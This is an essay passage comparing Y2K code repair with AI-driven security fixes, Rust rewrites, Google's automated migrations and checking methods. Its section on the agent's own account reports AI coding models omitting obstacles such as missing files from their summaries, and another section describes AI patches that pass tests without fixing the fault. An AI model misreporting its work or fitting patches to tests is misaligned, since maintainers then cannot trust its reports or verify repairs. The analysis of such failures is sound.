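A patch for a single AI-found flaw is usually the quickest repair, but it leaves similar mistakes elsewhere in the program. The owner could also isolate the system by disconnecting it from the internet or running the program in a sandbox, which limits what the program can reach on the computer. Like windowing, isolation leaves the flaw in place, and the protection ends when somebody reconnects the machine. Isolation is most useful for equipment that no longer receives patches. If the owner can do without the system, retiring it is safer.

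Fix on failure is a much worse strategy for security flaws than it was for Y2K. People can see a wrong date on an invoice, but an intruder tries to avoid notice and may have copied the data before anyone starts a repair.

Removing a whole class of flaw is the closest match to date expansion. The most important class is memory errors, in which a program reads or writes outside the memory it should be using. Wallach (2026), in *Solving the memory safety problem, once and for all*, gives the example of a password checker written in C, the language used for much of the world's basic software. The program reserves eight characters of memory for the password and also stores whether the password was correct. A long input overflows the reserved space and changes that result, so the program lets in someone who does not know the password.

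Wallach says roughly 70 per cent of reported vulnerabilities in critical systems such as Windows and the Chrome browser involve memory errors. Chrome already uses sandboxing to contain these errors but still has security problems. Memory-safe languages prevent common memory errors. Rust, the usual replacement for C, does this mainly through a compiler that rejects code that could cause them, unless the programmer has marked it "unsafe".

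Google has gradually rewritten sensitive parts of Android in Rust. Memory errors fell from 76 to 24 per cent of Android's vulnerabilities over six years, according to the Institute for Progress' *The Great Refactor* (2025). But Rust does not prevent logic errors, so a Rust program could still accept a forged certificate. A Rust program can also stop unexpectedly. Wallach notes that Rust code which did not allow for a missing value led to an outage at the internet company Cloudflare in November 2025.

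### TRACTOR, The Great Refactor and Bun

Rewriting old software by hand costs about $1,000 a line, or $1 trillion for a billion lines, according to an industry estimate cited by Wallach. He manages TRACTOR (Translating All C to Rust), a programme of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Its goal is to translate C into Rust automatically and match the work of a skilled Rust developer (DARPA, *Translating All C to Rust*). Six teams started in June 2025, and one of them, a group of four universities, received $5 million (Barrett-Wilt, 2025, *Translating Legacy Code for a Safer Future*). In his 2026 talk, Wallach said it was too early to tell which team was winning.

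By August 2026, Arvinte and Cornelius at Intel had tested their tool on 80 small projects of 150 to 3,000 lines (*IDEAS for TRACTOR*, 2026). When Claude Sonnet 4.6 did the translation, 75 projects passed all their tests, compared with 70 for GPT-5.4.

They also translated a program of about 112,000 lines that uses libgit2, a library for managing the history of source code. This cost roughly $2,500, or about 2 cents a line and 55 cents for each of 4,600 functions, data structures and variables. The team did not use the existing tests during translation, because it wanted to know how cheaply a developer could repair the result afterwards.

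The new program compiled as safe Rust but behaved differently from the old one. One command crashed immediately because the translation compared the memory addresses of two items instead of their contents. The model had also left some file operations unwritten. After a further $6.50 of AI use and 8 hours of human work, the program ran the official benchmark without crashing, and the command that had crashed gave exactly the right output on a test case. The repair was cheap, but the checks covered only part of what the program does.

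The Great Refactor, which the Institute for Progress proposed in August 2025, would create a non-profit organisation to rewrite 100 million lines of important open-source code in Rust before 2030. The organisation would also help maintainers and users switch to the new code. The project would cost about $100 million, or $1 a line, and the Institute estimates it would save about $2 billion.

That estimate assumes that attackers exploit 0.5 per cent of vulnerabilities, at an average cost of $4.8 million, and that every vulnerability costs $3,000 to fix. Avoiding one therefore saves an average of $27,000, of which $24,000 comes from preventing attacks. For the savings to reach $2 billion, the code would need to contain roughly one vulnerability per thousand lines, and 70 per cent of those would need to be memory errors. The result depends heavily on the share of vulnerabilities that attackers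 exploit, which AI could easily increase.

The project did not have secure funding when *IEEE Spectrum* covered it, according to daily.dev's summary, *AI code transforms C to Rust for safer software*. The summary put the limit of reliable AI translation at about 5,000 lines with human oversight, but developers have since far exceeded that limit.

The clearest example is Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs that has 22 million downloads a month. It was written in Zig, another language that is not memory-safe. In 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used Anthropic's Fable model to rewrite 535,496 lines in Rust, as Gergely recounts in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* The work took 11 days and cost $165,000 at list prices, or about 31 cents a line. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year, and says he would never have attempted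 it by hand.

A Microsoft job advertisement gave an even more ambitious goal of one engineer rewriting a million lines in a month. *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer* calls it dangerously naive to suggest that a few engineers with AI could modernise a system of several million lines within months. Bun shows that the pace is possible for at least one large program, but it had a very thorough set of tests, which much old software lacks.

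### When the deeper repair pays

Changing code also became cheaper during Y2K. Thomas says repairs cost $1 to $2 a line in 1996 and that automated tools later cut that to a few pennies. But GAO expected testing to take more than half of the budget, and cheaper changes don't reduce the cost of testing.

The same is true of rewriting. Suppose that, without a rewrite, 5 more memory flaws would turn up in a 50,000-line component over the next ten years. At the Institute's figure of $27,000 each, avoiding them is worth $135,000. Translating the component at Bun's price costs about $15,000. If it has good tests and checking the new version costs $50,000, the rewrite is worthwhile. If someone must first work out what the program should do and write the tests, at a cost of $300,000, patching is cheaper even if translation is free. With 20 flaws to come, avoiding them would be worth $540,000, and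 the rewrite would pay for itself whether or not the component already had good tests.

AI may reduce the cost of testing too. Arvinte and Cornelius had Claude Mythos Preview write tests for 68 small C libraries, at a median cost of $4.20 per library. On average the tests exercised 88 per cent of the branches (the alternative paths a program can take), and they were as useful for guiding translation as tests written by experts. But none of the libraries had more than 3,500 lines of code, and the method may not work as well on programs with millions.

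Tests that compare a new program with the old one also cannot show whether the old behaviour was right. Wallach asks what "equivalent" means when the old code is the only description of what a program should do. A translation that reproduces every quirk may preserve a mistake, but correcting a quirk may break something that depends on it. He thinks evidence of equivalence is harder to produce than the translation itself, and even a machine-checked proof would need a statement of what to prove.

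For this reason, it is usually better to start with part of a program. Wallach suggests parsers, the code that reads incoming files and messages, because attackers can send them whatever they like. He says parsers written by hand in C and C++ are arguably the source of 80 per cent of catalogued vulnerabilities. A parser also has a fairly clear job, so developers can run the old and new versions on the same files and compare the results. Software that controls hardware directly is a much poorer candidate, since it often needs unsafe code and some devices cannot run Rust. For an old factory controller with no tests and a few years left in service, isolation is probably the better choice.

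## Changing code by machine, then and now

Y2K teams had far more code to search than to change. *Y2K: The cost of test*, a trade magazine article written before the rollover, cites industry averages showing that about 60 of every 1,000 lines in a typical business program define a date or calculate with one, but windowing requires changes to only about 3. The tools of the 1990s were therefore mainly for finding dates. AI systems that repair code also have to find the code that needs changing first, and Google's systems still use some of the older methods to do it.

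### How Y2K tools found dates

COBOL has no special way of marking a date. A program stores a two-digit year as an ordinary number, so it looks the same as a quantity or a branch number. In the following five lines from an imaginary insurance program, each variable holds two digits, MOVE copies the first variable into the second, and PERFORM runs another part of the program.

```
1  MOVE POLICY-END-YY TO WS-HOLD
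2  IF WS-HOLD < TODAY-YY PERFORM CANCEL-POLICY
3  ADD 1 TO UPDATE-COUNT
4  MOVE BRANCH-NO TO WS-HOLD
5  IF WS-HOLD < 50 PERFORM PRINT-NORTHERN-FORM
```

Suppose it is 1999 and a policy ends in 2000. Line 2 compares 00 with 99, and because 00 is smaller, the program cancels a valid policy.

To find this fault, a tool first searched for variable names that suggested dates. In *Strategies for Solving the Y2K Problem*, Gothard and Rodner (1998), who built Y2K tools at the software company Intersolv, considered compiling the list of name patterns the most important step. Too many patterns would fill the results with variables that were not dates, while a missing pattern could leave a real date undiscovered, so they advised trying the list on sample code and adjusting it. In the example, a search for YY and DATE finds POLICY-END-YY and TODAY-YY, but also UPDATE-COUNT, which is not a date but contains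 the letters "DATE".

The user or the tool then marked the known dates, a step known as seeding, and rejected false matches such as UPDATE-COUNT.

Next, the tool followed the marked dates through the program. Line 1 copies a year into WS-HOLD, so WS-HOLD must also hold a year, although its name does not suggest it. Line 2 compares WS-HOLD with TODAY-YY, which is further evidence that it holds a year. If another line copied WS-HOLD into a second variable, the tool would mark that variable too, and it would continue until it found no more.

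Line 4 causes a conflict because the programmer has reused WS-HOLD for a branch number. If the user has marked BRANCH-NO as something other than a year, the tool can report that WS-HOLD seems to hold two kinds of value. Otherwise, a simple tool may mark BRANCH-NO as a year, along with every variable connected to it. Researchers call this pollution. Van Deursen and Moonen consider it the most serious problem with this kind of analysis in *An empirical study into COBOL type inferencing* (2001). They studied a remedy called subtyping, which roughly means that a tool can let values flow from one variable into another without treating the two as the same kind of thing.

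Finally, the tool applied the chosen repair. For windowing with a pivot of 30, it would insert a few lines before line 2 to expand both years to four digits. The program would then compare 2000 with 1999 and keep the policy.

But suppose the tool still treated WS-HOLD as a year in line 5 and windowed that comparison too. Branch 12 would become 2012 and the 50 would become 1950, so a northern branch would stop getting its form. This is a regression, a new fault caused by a change meant to fix something else. *An application of compiler technology to the year 2000 problem* (1999) describes a more precise method that follows each path through the program and determines what a variable holds at each place it appears. With that method, WS-HOLD can be treated as a year in line 2 and a branch number in line 5.

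The tool also had to recognise values that were not real dates. Gothard and Rodner warn that a year of 00 might mean 2000 or that nobody had filled in the field. If the month and day are also zero, the field is empty, and a window that does not check for this will turn it into the year 2000.

### AnnoDomini and the proof of repair rules

Eidorff, Henglein and colleagues (1999) describe AnnoDomini, a commercial tool they developed from programming-language research at DIKU, the University of Copenhagen's computer science department. A variable's type specifies what kind of value it can hold. COBOL has types for numbers and text but none for years, so AnnoDomini let the user add one.

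The user of AnnoDomini seeded some variables by specifying where, if anywhere, they contained a year. The tool then worked out the types of other variables from how the program used them. If the program copied one variable into another, both had to have the same type. If the types differed, AnnoDomini reported an error and showed the statement that caused it. The user then had to decide whether the error came from a mistake in the seeding or a real Y2K fault. The tool suggested corrections, such as changing a variable's declaration or adding a conversion between two-digit and four-digit years.

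AnnoDomini also issued warnings for comparisons and calculations when it could not determine whether the values contained years. This was useful because a tool that reports only conflicts may miss a date that nobody has marked.

Once the user had chosen a safe format for each variable, the tool did the rest automatically. For example, it could expand a date from six digits to eight, add the necessary conversions, and replace calculations on two-digit years with calls to library routines tested for that purpose. The analysis and conversion engine alone had 60,000 lines of code. Eidorff and colleagues don't report how many faults the tool found or missed, or how much time it saved, so their article explains a sound method but is weak evidence of how well it worked.

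A repair rule can be checked more rigorously than a repair made by hand. In *Verification of Year 2000 conversion rules using the ACL2 theorem prover*, Kaufmann (2000) used software that checks mathematical proofs to verify repair rules at the computer services company EDS. The rules allowed for special values that were not dates, and EDS built many of the rules into its COBOL repair tool. Such a proof covers every program in which the rule's assumptions hold, but it cannot show that the tool has found all the dates.

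### What a line cost

According to Thomas, repairing a line of code cost $1 to $2 in 1996, but the price then fell to a few cents. People had expected it to pass $4 by 1998 because skilled programmers were becoming scarce. Thomas cites no source for these figures.

The starting price is plausible. According to Washington Technology's *Is the Price Right?* (1996), the analysis firm Gartner assumed $1.10 a line when it estimated the worldwide cost. But in Route Fifty's *Fixing code for turn of century will cost government big bucks* (1995), Dean Mesterharm, a senior Social Security official, put the cost of going through the code at 30 to 40 cents a line. The agency had 30 million lines to examine and expected this to take 300 employee-years. At his price, the work would cost $9 million to $12 million, or $30,000 to $40,000 per employee-year, which would cover a salary but not much else.

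Finding the date routines that needed repair was expensive, but a good tool could lower the price by doing much of the search automatically. In 1996, Charles Billingsley of the research firm Input said about 80 per cent of date routines needed no change, because the software did not use them in calculations. Bruce Hall of Gartner rightly replied that organisations would still have to pay someone to find out which routines those were. He also disputed the percentage. One Gartner client had found about a million date routines in 55 million lines of code, and 75 per cent of those routines might need repair.

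A rough calculation shows how much of the price was for work other than editing. If 3 lines in 1,000 need changing, a price of $1 for every line in the program comes to about $330 for each line changed, and a price of 3 cents comes to $10. A tool that finds and changes dates automatically could plausibly do the work for $10 per changed line, but that would leave little money for testing by people.

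Other evidence suggests that the full cost was more than a few cents a line. CFO's *Testing the Code* reports that a licence for CodeEyes, a tool that checked COBOL programs after repair, cost 5 to 12 cents a line. The engine maker Pratt & Whitney bought one even though it had finished its repairs ahead of schedule. AgileConnection's *The Y2K Bust* scorns tools that supposedly repaired code for pennies and calls their developers crackpots.

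Thomas's figure is therefore believable as the price of running a repair tool, but probably too low for all the work of getting a program back into service. Even so, cheaper tools may help explain why countries that started late had so few failures.

Purdue University wrote its own program to scan for date problems instead of buying one. *The Year 2000*, an account of the project, reports that staff converted 66 COBOL subsystems in 6,600 hours over two and a half years, an average of 100 hours per subsystem.

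### The AI repair loop

An AI repair system uses a language model to write code changes and ordinary programming tools to check them. The system finds the code to fix, proposes a change, and builds the program by turning the source code into a form that can run. Building reveals some mistakes before any test starts. The system then runs the tests and revises the change if the build or a test fails. A person reviews the result.

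Google's work on identifiers closely resembles date expansion. Its advertising business uses numbers to identify users, merchants and campaigns. Many of these were 32-bit integers, which cannot exceed 2,147,483,647. Google was running out of numbers, and an ID that passed the limit would become negative and could cause outages, so Google had to widen the IDs to 64 bits and change the programs that used them.

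Google's advertising code has more than 500 million lines. Google expected the full job of widening IDs to take hundreds of engineer-years by hand, according to *How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?* (Nikolov, Codecasa and colleagues, 2025). *Migrating Code At Scale With LLMs At Google* (Ziftci, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that developers had already spent about two years widening one ID by hand.

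Ziftci and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with an imaginary toy shop, where the first bit of a toy's ID shows whether the shop's supplier made it after 2024. The program reads that bit by shifting a 32-bit ID by 31 places, but a 64-bit ID needs a shift of 63. The old line still compiles, so a developer who only changes the ID's declared size could easily miss it. Searching for the ID's name finds the line but doesn't show that the 31 is wrong.

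To find such code, the system starts with one ID and looks up every direct reference to it in an index of Google's code. It then looks for references to those references, up to five steps away, much as Y2K tools followed a date from one variable to another. The search deliberately collects too many places, and simple rules remove those that are clearly irrelevant. Developers examine any that the rules cannot classify.

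The model receives the whole file, suggestions about which lines to change, and a short instruction in English. It can also change other lines. The instruction calls for test IDs larger than 10 billion, because a test with a small ID such as 1 would pass even if the program could not handle large IDs. Y2K teams needed test dates after 1999 for the same reason.

The system makes three attempts at each file. It first rejects any attempt that is incomplete or changes only the spacing, then checks that the new code has valid syntax and differs from the old code in substance. Next, it uses the model to check whether the change was necessary. It leaves the most resource-intensive checks for last, building the program and running its existing tests. If several attempts pass, it picks one at random. If none does, a developer makes the change.

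When a change fails, Google's more general migration toolkit can also give the model the changed files and the error message and prompt it for a correction. Google trained the model on past failures and the edits that fixed them, and Nikolov and colleagues found that it could often repair its own changes. The toolkit also tries different versions of the instruction in parallel, since a wording that works for one file may fail for another.

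Passing the tests does not prove that a change is correct. At Google, a developer inspects it and then sends it to the team that owns the code for approval.

### What Google achieved

In twelve months, three developers used the system to widen 39 IDs, which required 595 code changes. The model wrote 36 per cent of these changes without human edits and another 38 per cent that developers then altered. Developers wrote the remaining 26 per cent. The model made 69 per cent of the edits, measured in characters.

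One ID affected 418 files and another only one, so comparing 39 IDs in a year directly with one ID in two years would be misleading. The developers estimated that the system halved the total time, but nobody had timed the work, and all three had given feedback while the system was being built. The model wrote enough of the code to make their estimate reasonable, though not precise.

Most failures were mundane. The model sometimes reformatted code or added comments instead of making the required change. Some files were too long for it to process at once, and it did poorly with Dart, a programming language that was relatively rare in its training data. Nikolov and colleagues add that a person usually had to undo some of the model's edits because they were wrong or unnecessary.

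Google used the same approach to update old tests from JUnit 3, a framework for testing Java programs, to JUnit 4. In three months it changed 5,359 files and more than 149,000 lines, and about 87 per cent of the AI-written code was committed unchanged. Engineers could not review changes as fast as the model could produce them, so Google limited the number it generated each week.

Another project replaced Joda-Time, an old Java library for dates and times. Some of its types had no exact equivalent in the new library. Google could not change every program at once, so the model sometimes had to insert conversions where new code met old code, much like the bridges between two-digit and four-digit systems in Y2K. Technical leads estimated a time saving of about 89 per cent for small groups of files. Large groups were harder because they required careful ordering and coordination with reviewers.

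### From migrations to security flaws

Widening an ID means making similar changes in many places. Fixing a security flaw may take only one small change, but the repair system first has to find the cause. An input that triggers the flaw helps, because the system can rerun it after the repair to check that the flaw is gone. The ordinary tests can show whether the change has broken something else.

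DARPA tested this kind of repair in its AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest that ended in August 2025. The organisers planted flaws in real open-source software, and each team's system had to find and patch them without human help. In the final, the systems together found 54 of 70 planted flaws and patched 43. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted, and produced patches for 11 of them. DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task.

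The cost per task was far below the $3,000 per vulnerability that the Institute for Progress assumed, but the lower figure leaves out much of what a maintainer would have to do, such as reviewing and releasing the patch.

In October 2025, Google DeepMind introduced CodeMender, an AI agent that repairs security flaws. It uses a debugger to trace a failure to its cause, then checks its proposed patch with tests and other analysis tools. A separate model compares the old and new code to look for regressions. In its first six months, CodeMender contributed 72 fixes to open-source projects, some as large as 4.5 million lines. Human researchers reviewed every patch before submitting it.

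CodeMender can also make a class of flaws harder to exploit. Google DeepMind used it on parts of libwebp, an image library with a memory error that attackers exploited against iPhones in 2023. The agent added annotations that make the compiler insert checks on memory boundaries, which also protect against similar errors that nobody has found yet.

These systems already look dated. Ziftci and colleagues note that newer Gemini models can read much longer files, which removes one cause of failure. The 2026 rewrite of Bun covered roughly 49,000 lines a day, compared with about 1,700 in Google's JUnit project. This difference overstates the progress in AI, because Google limited the model's pace for the sake of its reviewers. Still, models can now attempt rewrites that were previously too large.

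### Rules or models

Rule-based tools give more repeatable results. A rule that handles a line correctly today will handle an identical line the same way tomorrow. Google kept the same version of its model throughout the ID project and used the setting that should make its answers most predictable, but the results still varied. Developers liked being able to try again after a failure, but were less happy about not knowing how many attempts it would take or whether they would end up doing the work by hand.

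Models handle odd cases better than rule-based tools do. Updating a JUnit test is fairly simple for a person, but Google considered a purely rule-based conversion infeasible because programmers had written the tests in so many ways. A rule for each variation would have taken too long to write and maintain.

Google's removal of old experiments is another example. Its programs contain thousands of switches that turn experimental features on and off, and developers have to remove those that are no longer needed. A switch often has a different name in test files than in the main program, so an ordinary search does not find it. Google gives the model both files and prompts it to mark the matching switch, which it can identify from the similar name and the way the test uses it. In the insurance example, a model that processed all five lines would have a good chance of detecting that WS-HOLD had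 two uses.

Rules are usually easier to review than a model's edits. An expert can check a rule once, as Kaufmann did, and then focus on whether the tool applied it in the right places. With a model, the reviewer has to read each change, because a good edit in one file doesn't guarantee a good edit in the next. This difference matters more as the number of changes grows. Google had 306 reviewers in 149 teams for the ID project, which few open-source maintainers could match.

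Nikolov and colleagues recommend combining conventional tools with an AI model. Google uses conventional tools to find code and check its structure, and uses the model mainly to write the changes. The conventional tools are cheaper to run and can catch simple mistakes, such as the model editing code it should have left alone. Nikolov and colleagues also found that asking the model to plan the whole job was often unnecessary and made the system more complicated.

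A model can also write the rule. Ziftci and colleagues mention MELT, a research tool that uses GPT-4 to derive rules for updating Python programs from changes that developers have already made. Writing a rule would be wasted effort for a security flaw that occurs in one place, where a direct patch is better. But if the same mistake appears in 500 places, a maintainer would do better to have the model write one rule, check it carefully, and let an ordinary tool apply it. The maintainer could then review the exceptions by hand instead of reading 500 separately written patches.

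## Checking that the repairs are right

A repaired program can run and still give wrong answers, so Y2K teams put much of their effort into checking. GAO (1998) estimated that testing took 50 to 70 per cent of the time and resources that went into conversion.

### Four levels of testing

GAO's *A Testing Guide*, published in November 1998, first tells agencies to organise their testing and then describes four levels of test, each covering more than the last. The insurance program that cancelled a valid policy because 00 is smaller than 99 can illustrate these levels.

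A unit test runs one piece of software alone. The tester might enter a policy that ends in 2000 and check that the comparison no longer leads to a cancellation. A software integration test runs several pieces together, for example to check that the printing routine can still read the dates it receives. A system acceptance test runs the whole system, perhaps through a full night of renewals, and compares the results with what its users need. An end-to-end test covers all the systems behind one line of business, including those of other organisations, such as the bank that collects the premiums.

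The last level matters because two correct programs can still fail together. GAO describes a system that tracked nuclear material at the US Department of Energy's Oak Ridge site. After the rollover, one part of the system began naming files with four-digit years, while the software that transferred the files expected two-digit years. Either format would have worked if both parts had used it. Staff found the fault in a test over the New Year weekend, when the system was normally idle, and moved the data on magnetic tape until they had corrected it.

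The largest end-to-end tests were military. GAO's *Defense Computers* (1999) describes how NORAD, the command that watches for air and missile attacks on North America, identified the 65 systems it needed to give a warning. It set the clocks of its mission support systems forward to 1 January 2000 and checked that threat reports still reached the command centres. But the first exercises left out some communications and intelligence systems because their repairs were unfinished. The commands expected later tests to cover them.

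Setting a live system's clock forward to 2000 could make the system delete records as expired or send out bills early. GAO warned agencies to take precautions before testing on working systems. One alternative was a tool such as TicToc, which, according to CFO, cost $10,000 to $30,000 and gave a program a false date without changing the computer's clock.

### The dates worth testing

Midnight on 31 December 1999 was only one of the risky moments. GAO and CFO list several others, and the reasons differ.

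| Date | Why it was risky |
|---|---|
| 1 July 1999 | Many US states began their 2000 financial year |
| 21 August 1999 | The week counter used by GPS satellites returned to zero |
| 9 September 1999 | Some programs used 9/9/99 to mark the last record in a file |
| 1 October 1999 | The federal government began its 2000 financial year |
| 31 December 1999 and 1 January 2000 | The two-digit year went from 99 to 00 |
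| 3 January 2000 | First business day, when many systems did their first real work |
| 10 January 2000 | First date of the year with seven digits (1/10/2000) |
| 29 February 2000 | Some programs did not treat 2000 as a leap year |

The leap day was worth testing. On 29 February 2000, a Louisiana system that checked eligibility for Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, rejected the date as invalid. GAO reports an interruption of about 10 hours.

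A team also had to know how much of the software its tests had exercised. GAO suggested measuring this as a share of the code that depended on dates, since testing other code would reveal little about Y2K. It also suggested comparing the number of defects found with the number expected. If a test found very few defects, the repairs might be good or the test might be poor, and a forecast made beforehand gave the team some idea which. Neither government nor industry had an accepted standard for any of these measures, so one agency could report its software as tested after much less thorough testing than another agency had done.

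### Independent verification

Programmers tend to test for the mistakes they thought of while making the repair. In independent verification, people or tools that had no part in the repair check it. For Y2K repairs, this usually meant examining the code as well as running it. ESJ's *Countdown to Year 2000* (1999) quotes Kevin Coyne, whose company sold such a service, as saying that testing simulates future dates, while verification searches the data and program logic for date fields that the repairers missed. Each method can find faults that the other misses, because some faulty code looks correct and some is never run in a test.

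The Defense Department was late to arrange independent evaluation of its end-to-end tests. It set up an office for this in February 1999, but when GAO reported in June, the office had still not decided how to measure confidence in a test result. The department conceded that it should have arranged the evaluation while designing the tests, and it promised audits by its Inspector General and money for independent verification.

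An outside check is less useful when nobody has agreed what counts as a pass. In early 1999 the Health Care Financing Administration, which ran Medicare, said 54 of its 78 external systems were compliant. Joel Willemssen of GAO said none of them were. The agency replied that the exceptions it had allowed in certifying those systems were minor, and that its independent contractor agreed, according to *Will HCFA be able to pay up on Jan. 1, 2000?* Willemssen told Congress that the agency's progress was "considerably overstated", according to The Gray Sheet's *HCFA Y2K Progress For "Mission-Critical" Systems Overstated, GAO Says*.

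Two outside checkers reached opposite conclusions, and they disagreed mostly about whether a system with known exceptions could be called compliant. A published list of the exceptions would have been more useful to a hospital awaiting payment than either total.

### How many faults the repairs left

Estimates of the faults in repaired code differ by a factor of more than a hundred.

| Estimate | Faults per 100,000 lines | Basis |
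|---|---|---|
| Capers Jones, Software Productivity Research | about 700 | His calculation of one per 144 repaired lines |
| Gartner | 10 to 100 | Forecast of what would remain after repair |
| Galorath Inc. | about 18 | Model of one client's 44 million lines, after testing |
| Worked example in ESJ | 6 | 2,000 changed lines in a million, 3 per cent wrong |

The highest figure, one defect per 144 lines, is hard to believe. ESJ reports that Jones found almost 800 defects in the average program under repair, mostly "bad fixes" rather than missed dates. If the figure counts all lines, programmers using windowing, which changes only about 3 lines in 1,000, would have made more than two mistakes for each line they changed. If Jones counted only the changed lines, the average program must have had about 115,000 of them. Neither seems likely, although date expansion would change many more lines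 than windowing.

The lower estimates agree more closely. Steve Angelo of the code inspection company Reasoning told ESJ that even the best programmer makes three errors in every 100 changes. The example in ESJ's *Fault Free Software* (1999) uses the same rate, taken from a study of software reengineering projects. At 3 changed lines per 1,000, that rate gives about 9 faults per 100,000 lines, close to the bottom of Gartner's range. Galorath's model, described in ESJ's *Post-2000 Errors* (1999), predicted more than 8,000 new defects across 682 systems. It also predicted that the company would find and repair only about 35 per cent of them in the first year, because most would be side effects unrelated to dates.

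All of these people had something to sell, though, and most of the figures are forecasts. Pratt & Whitney checked its repairs in a pilot on 400 programs, some repaired and some left alone because they seemed not to use dates. Its verification tool found that 3 per cent of the repaired programs needed another change, CFO reports, and found no errors in the programs left alone. All the bugs were minor, but a company in more of a hurry probably did worse. Even so, the result is far from the estimate in Communications of the ACM's *Ten Myths About Y2K Inspections* that 70 per cent of first fixes are wrong.

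### The satellite failure

The most serious American military failure of the rollover may have been caused by a bad repair. Shortly after midnight Greenwich Mean Time, the Defense Department could no longer process information from one of its satellite intelligence systems. On 1 January the Deputy Secretary of Defense called it a Y2K failure and said the problem was in the ground station that processed the data, while the satellite was working. Backup procedures let the department meet its most urgent needs, though at less than its normal peacetime level of activity. GAO reports that the ground system was fully working again on 3 January.

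Thomas gives a different account in his 2017 lecture. He says a "self-inflicted Y2K mis-fix" stopped all processing for two and a half hours, and that the repair for this failure left only a trickle of data from five satellites for several days.

The two accounts agree on most points. A complete loss followed by partial service fits GAO's description, and "several days" is loose but defensible for a recovery on 3 January. Only Thomas gives a cause, in one line of a long list of incidents, without saying what the faulty change was or who made it. GAO's January testimony repeats what the Deputy Secretary said about where the fault was, but not what caused it, and GAO's longer review in September adds nothing.

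The timing of the failure doesn't show whether the cause was an unrepaired date fault or a mistake in code added to handle the rollover, since either would have appeared at that moment. Nothing in GAO's reports shows that this ground station was one of the intelligence systems missing from NORAD's early exercises, so the reports don't support linking the failure to that omission.

GAO's reports therefore establish that a ground station failed because of the date change. Thomas's version, in which a faulty repair caused the failure, is consistent with the reports and plausible, but unproven. The cause matters because a date the repairers had missed would call for a more thorough search, while a fault they had introduced would call for better testing of the repair.

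### Patches that pass every test and are still wrong

AI repair systems often generate patches until one passes the tests. The more patches a system generates, the more likely one is to pass without fixing the fault, so the quality of the tests matters more than it did with human repairers.

Suppose the insurer has a single test for its faulty program. The test sets the year to 1999, enters a policy that ends in 2000, and checks that the program sends no cancellation letter. Each of these three patches passes.

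| Patch | What is still wrong |
|---|---|
| Stop sending cancellation letters | The program still cancels the policy, and now the customer doesn't know |
| Delete the comparison of years | The program never cancels expired policies |
| Skip the comparison if the policy year is 00 | The program still cancels policies that end in 2001 |

The first patch hides the symptom, the second deletes a comparison the program needs, and the third works only for the case being tested. Somebody has to think of more tests to catch the last two. A test with a policy that ended in 1998 would expose the deleted comparison, and one with a policy ending in 2001 would expose the special case for 00.

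Security patches can go wrong in the same ways. The usual test is to rerun an input that crashed the program. If that input is a file, a patch that rejects only that file will pass, even if an attacker can reach the same memory error with a slightly different one. A patch that rejects every large file may remove the vulnerability, but it also stops users from opening legitimate large files.

### What experts find in patches that pass

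Researchers have measured the problem mostly on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. An issue counts as solved if the AI's patch passes a selection of the project's tests.

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, ran the developers' full set of tests on passing patches from three AI systems, and 7.8 per cent failed. They then generated new tests to expose differences between the AI patches and those written by human developers, and found that 29.6 per cent of the passing patches behaved differently. A difference need not be an error, since a problem can have several good solutions, so the researchers inspected the differing patches by hand. They judged 28.6 per cent of these certainly wrong, or about 8 per cent of all the passing patches. They concluded that the benchmark overstated success rates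 by about 6 percentage points.

For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the evaluation group METR had four maintainers from three of the projects review 296 AI-written patches and say whether they would accept them. Because reviewers are not perfectly consistent, METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted, and they approved only 68 per cent. After adjusting for this, METR found that the maintainers would still have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests.

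The difference between 8 per cent and half comes largely from what each study counted. A maintainer may refuse a correct patch because it is hard to read or ignores the project's conventions, and METR counted those refusals along with patches that did not work or broke other code. The AI systems also had no chance to revise their patches after a review, as a human contributor would. The newest of them dated from the second half of 2025, and current models are considerably better. The lower figure is the better guide to the share of passing patches that are wrong, but it is a minimum because it includes only patches that the researchers were sure were wrong. Both studies dealt mainly with ordinary bugs, and an attacker will look much harder for a flaw in a security patch than a normal user would.

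Some checks take little effort. A maintainer can hide some tests from the AI system, which makes it harder for a patch to fit only the tests. Comparing the old and new programs on thousands of generated inputs will often expose a missing function. Reading the patch is slower, but a person who knows the program would spot any of the three bad insurance patches within a minute.

### What a machine-checked proof adds

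A proof can cover every possible input, while tests cover only the inputs that somebody tried. Whoever writes the proof states a property, such as "this program never reads memory outside the space reserved for it", and writes out an argument that the code has it. A separate program then checks each step. If an AI model writes a bad proof, the checker rejects it, so nobody has to trust the model.

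The difficulty with formal verification used to be the labour. Verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel (the core that controls the rest of the computer), took 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic described a project with its partner Theorem in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*. Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. In some cases it had to patch bugs first, because a program can't be proved free of a bug it has.

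One result concerns a library for RISC-V, a type of processor chip. It proves that certain test programs built from the library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. This is a much stronger guarantee than any number of successful tests, but it covers only these programs, which are single-threaded (they do one thing at a time). It does not extend to other programs that use the library differently.

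The larger limit is that a proof covers only the property someone chose to prove. A proof that a program has no memory errors doesn't show that its answers are right. The insurance program with its comparison deleted would pass, because it can fail to cancel expired policies without making a memory error. For a patch, it would often be most useful to prove that the new program behaves exactly like the old one except on the inputs that triggered the flaw. Somebody would still have to describe those inputs correctly, because the checker will accept a valid proof of the wrong statement.

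### The agent's own account

An AI agent usually finishes a repair with a summary of what it did, which is convenient for a maintainer but weak evidence. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that in two of its tests, the new models failed more often than their predecessor to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions.

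An omission like this can make a repair look better tested than it is. If the file with the test data was missing, the agent may have run only half the tests and still truthfully reported that all the tests it ran had passed. The maintainer should rerun the tests on a clean copy of the program and read the log, including the list of tests that did not run. Medicare's administrators had also certified their own systems, with exceptions that became an issue only when GAO looked into them.

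A second AI model can review the patch, as in Google DeepMind's CodeMender. This is better than relying on the first model's summary, but the review is less independent than it appears if both models learned from similar data and tend to overlook the same things.

### An illustrative sum

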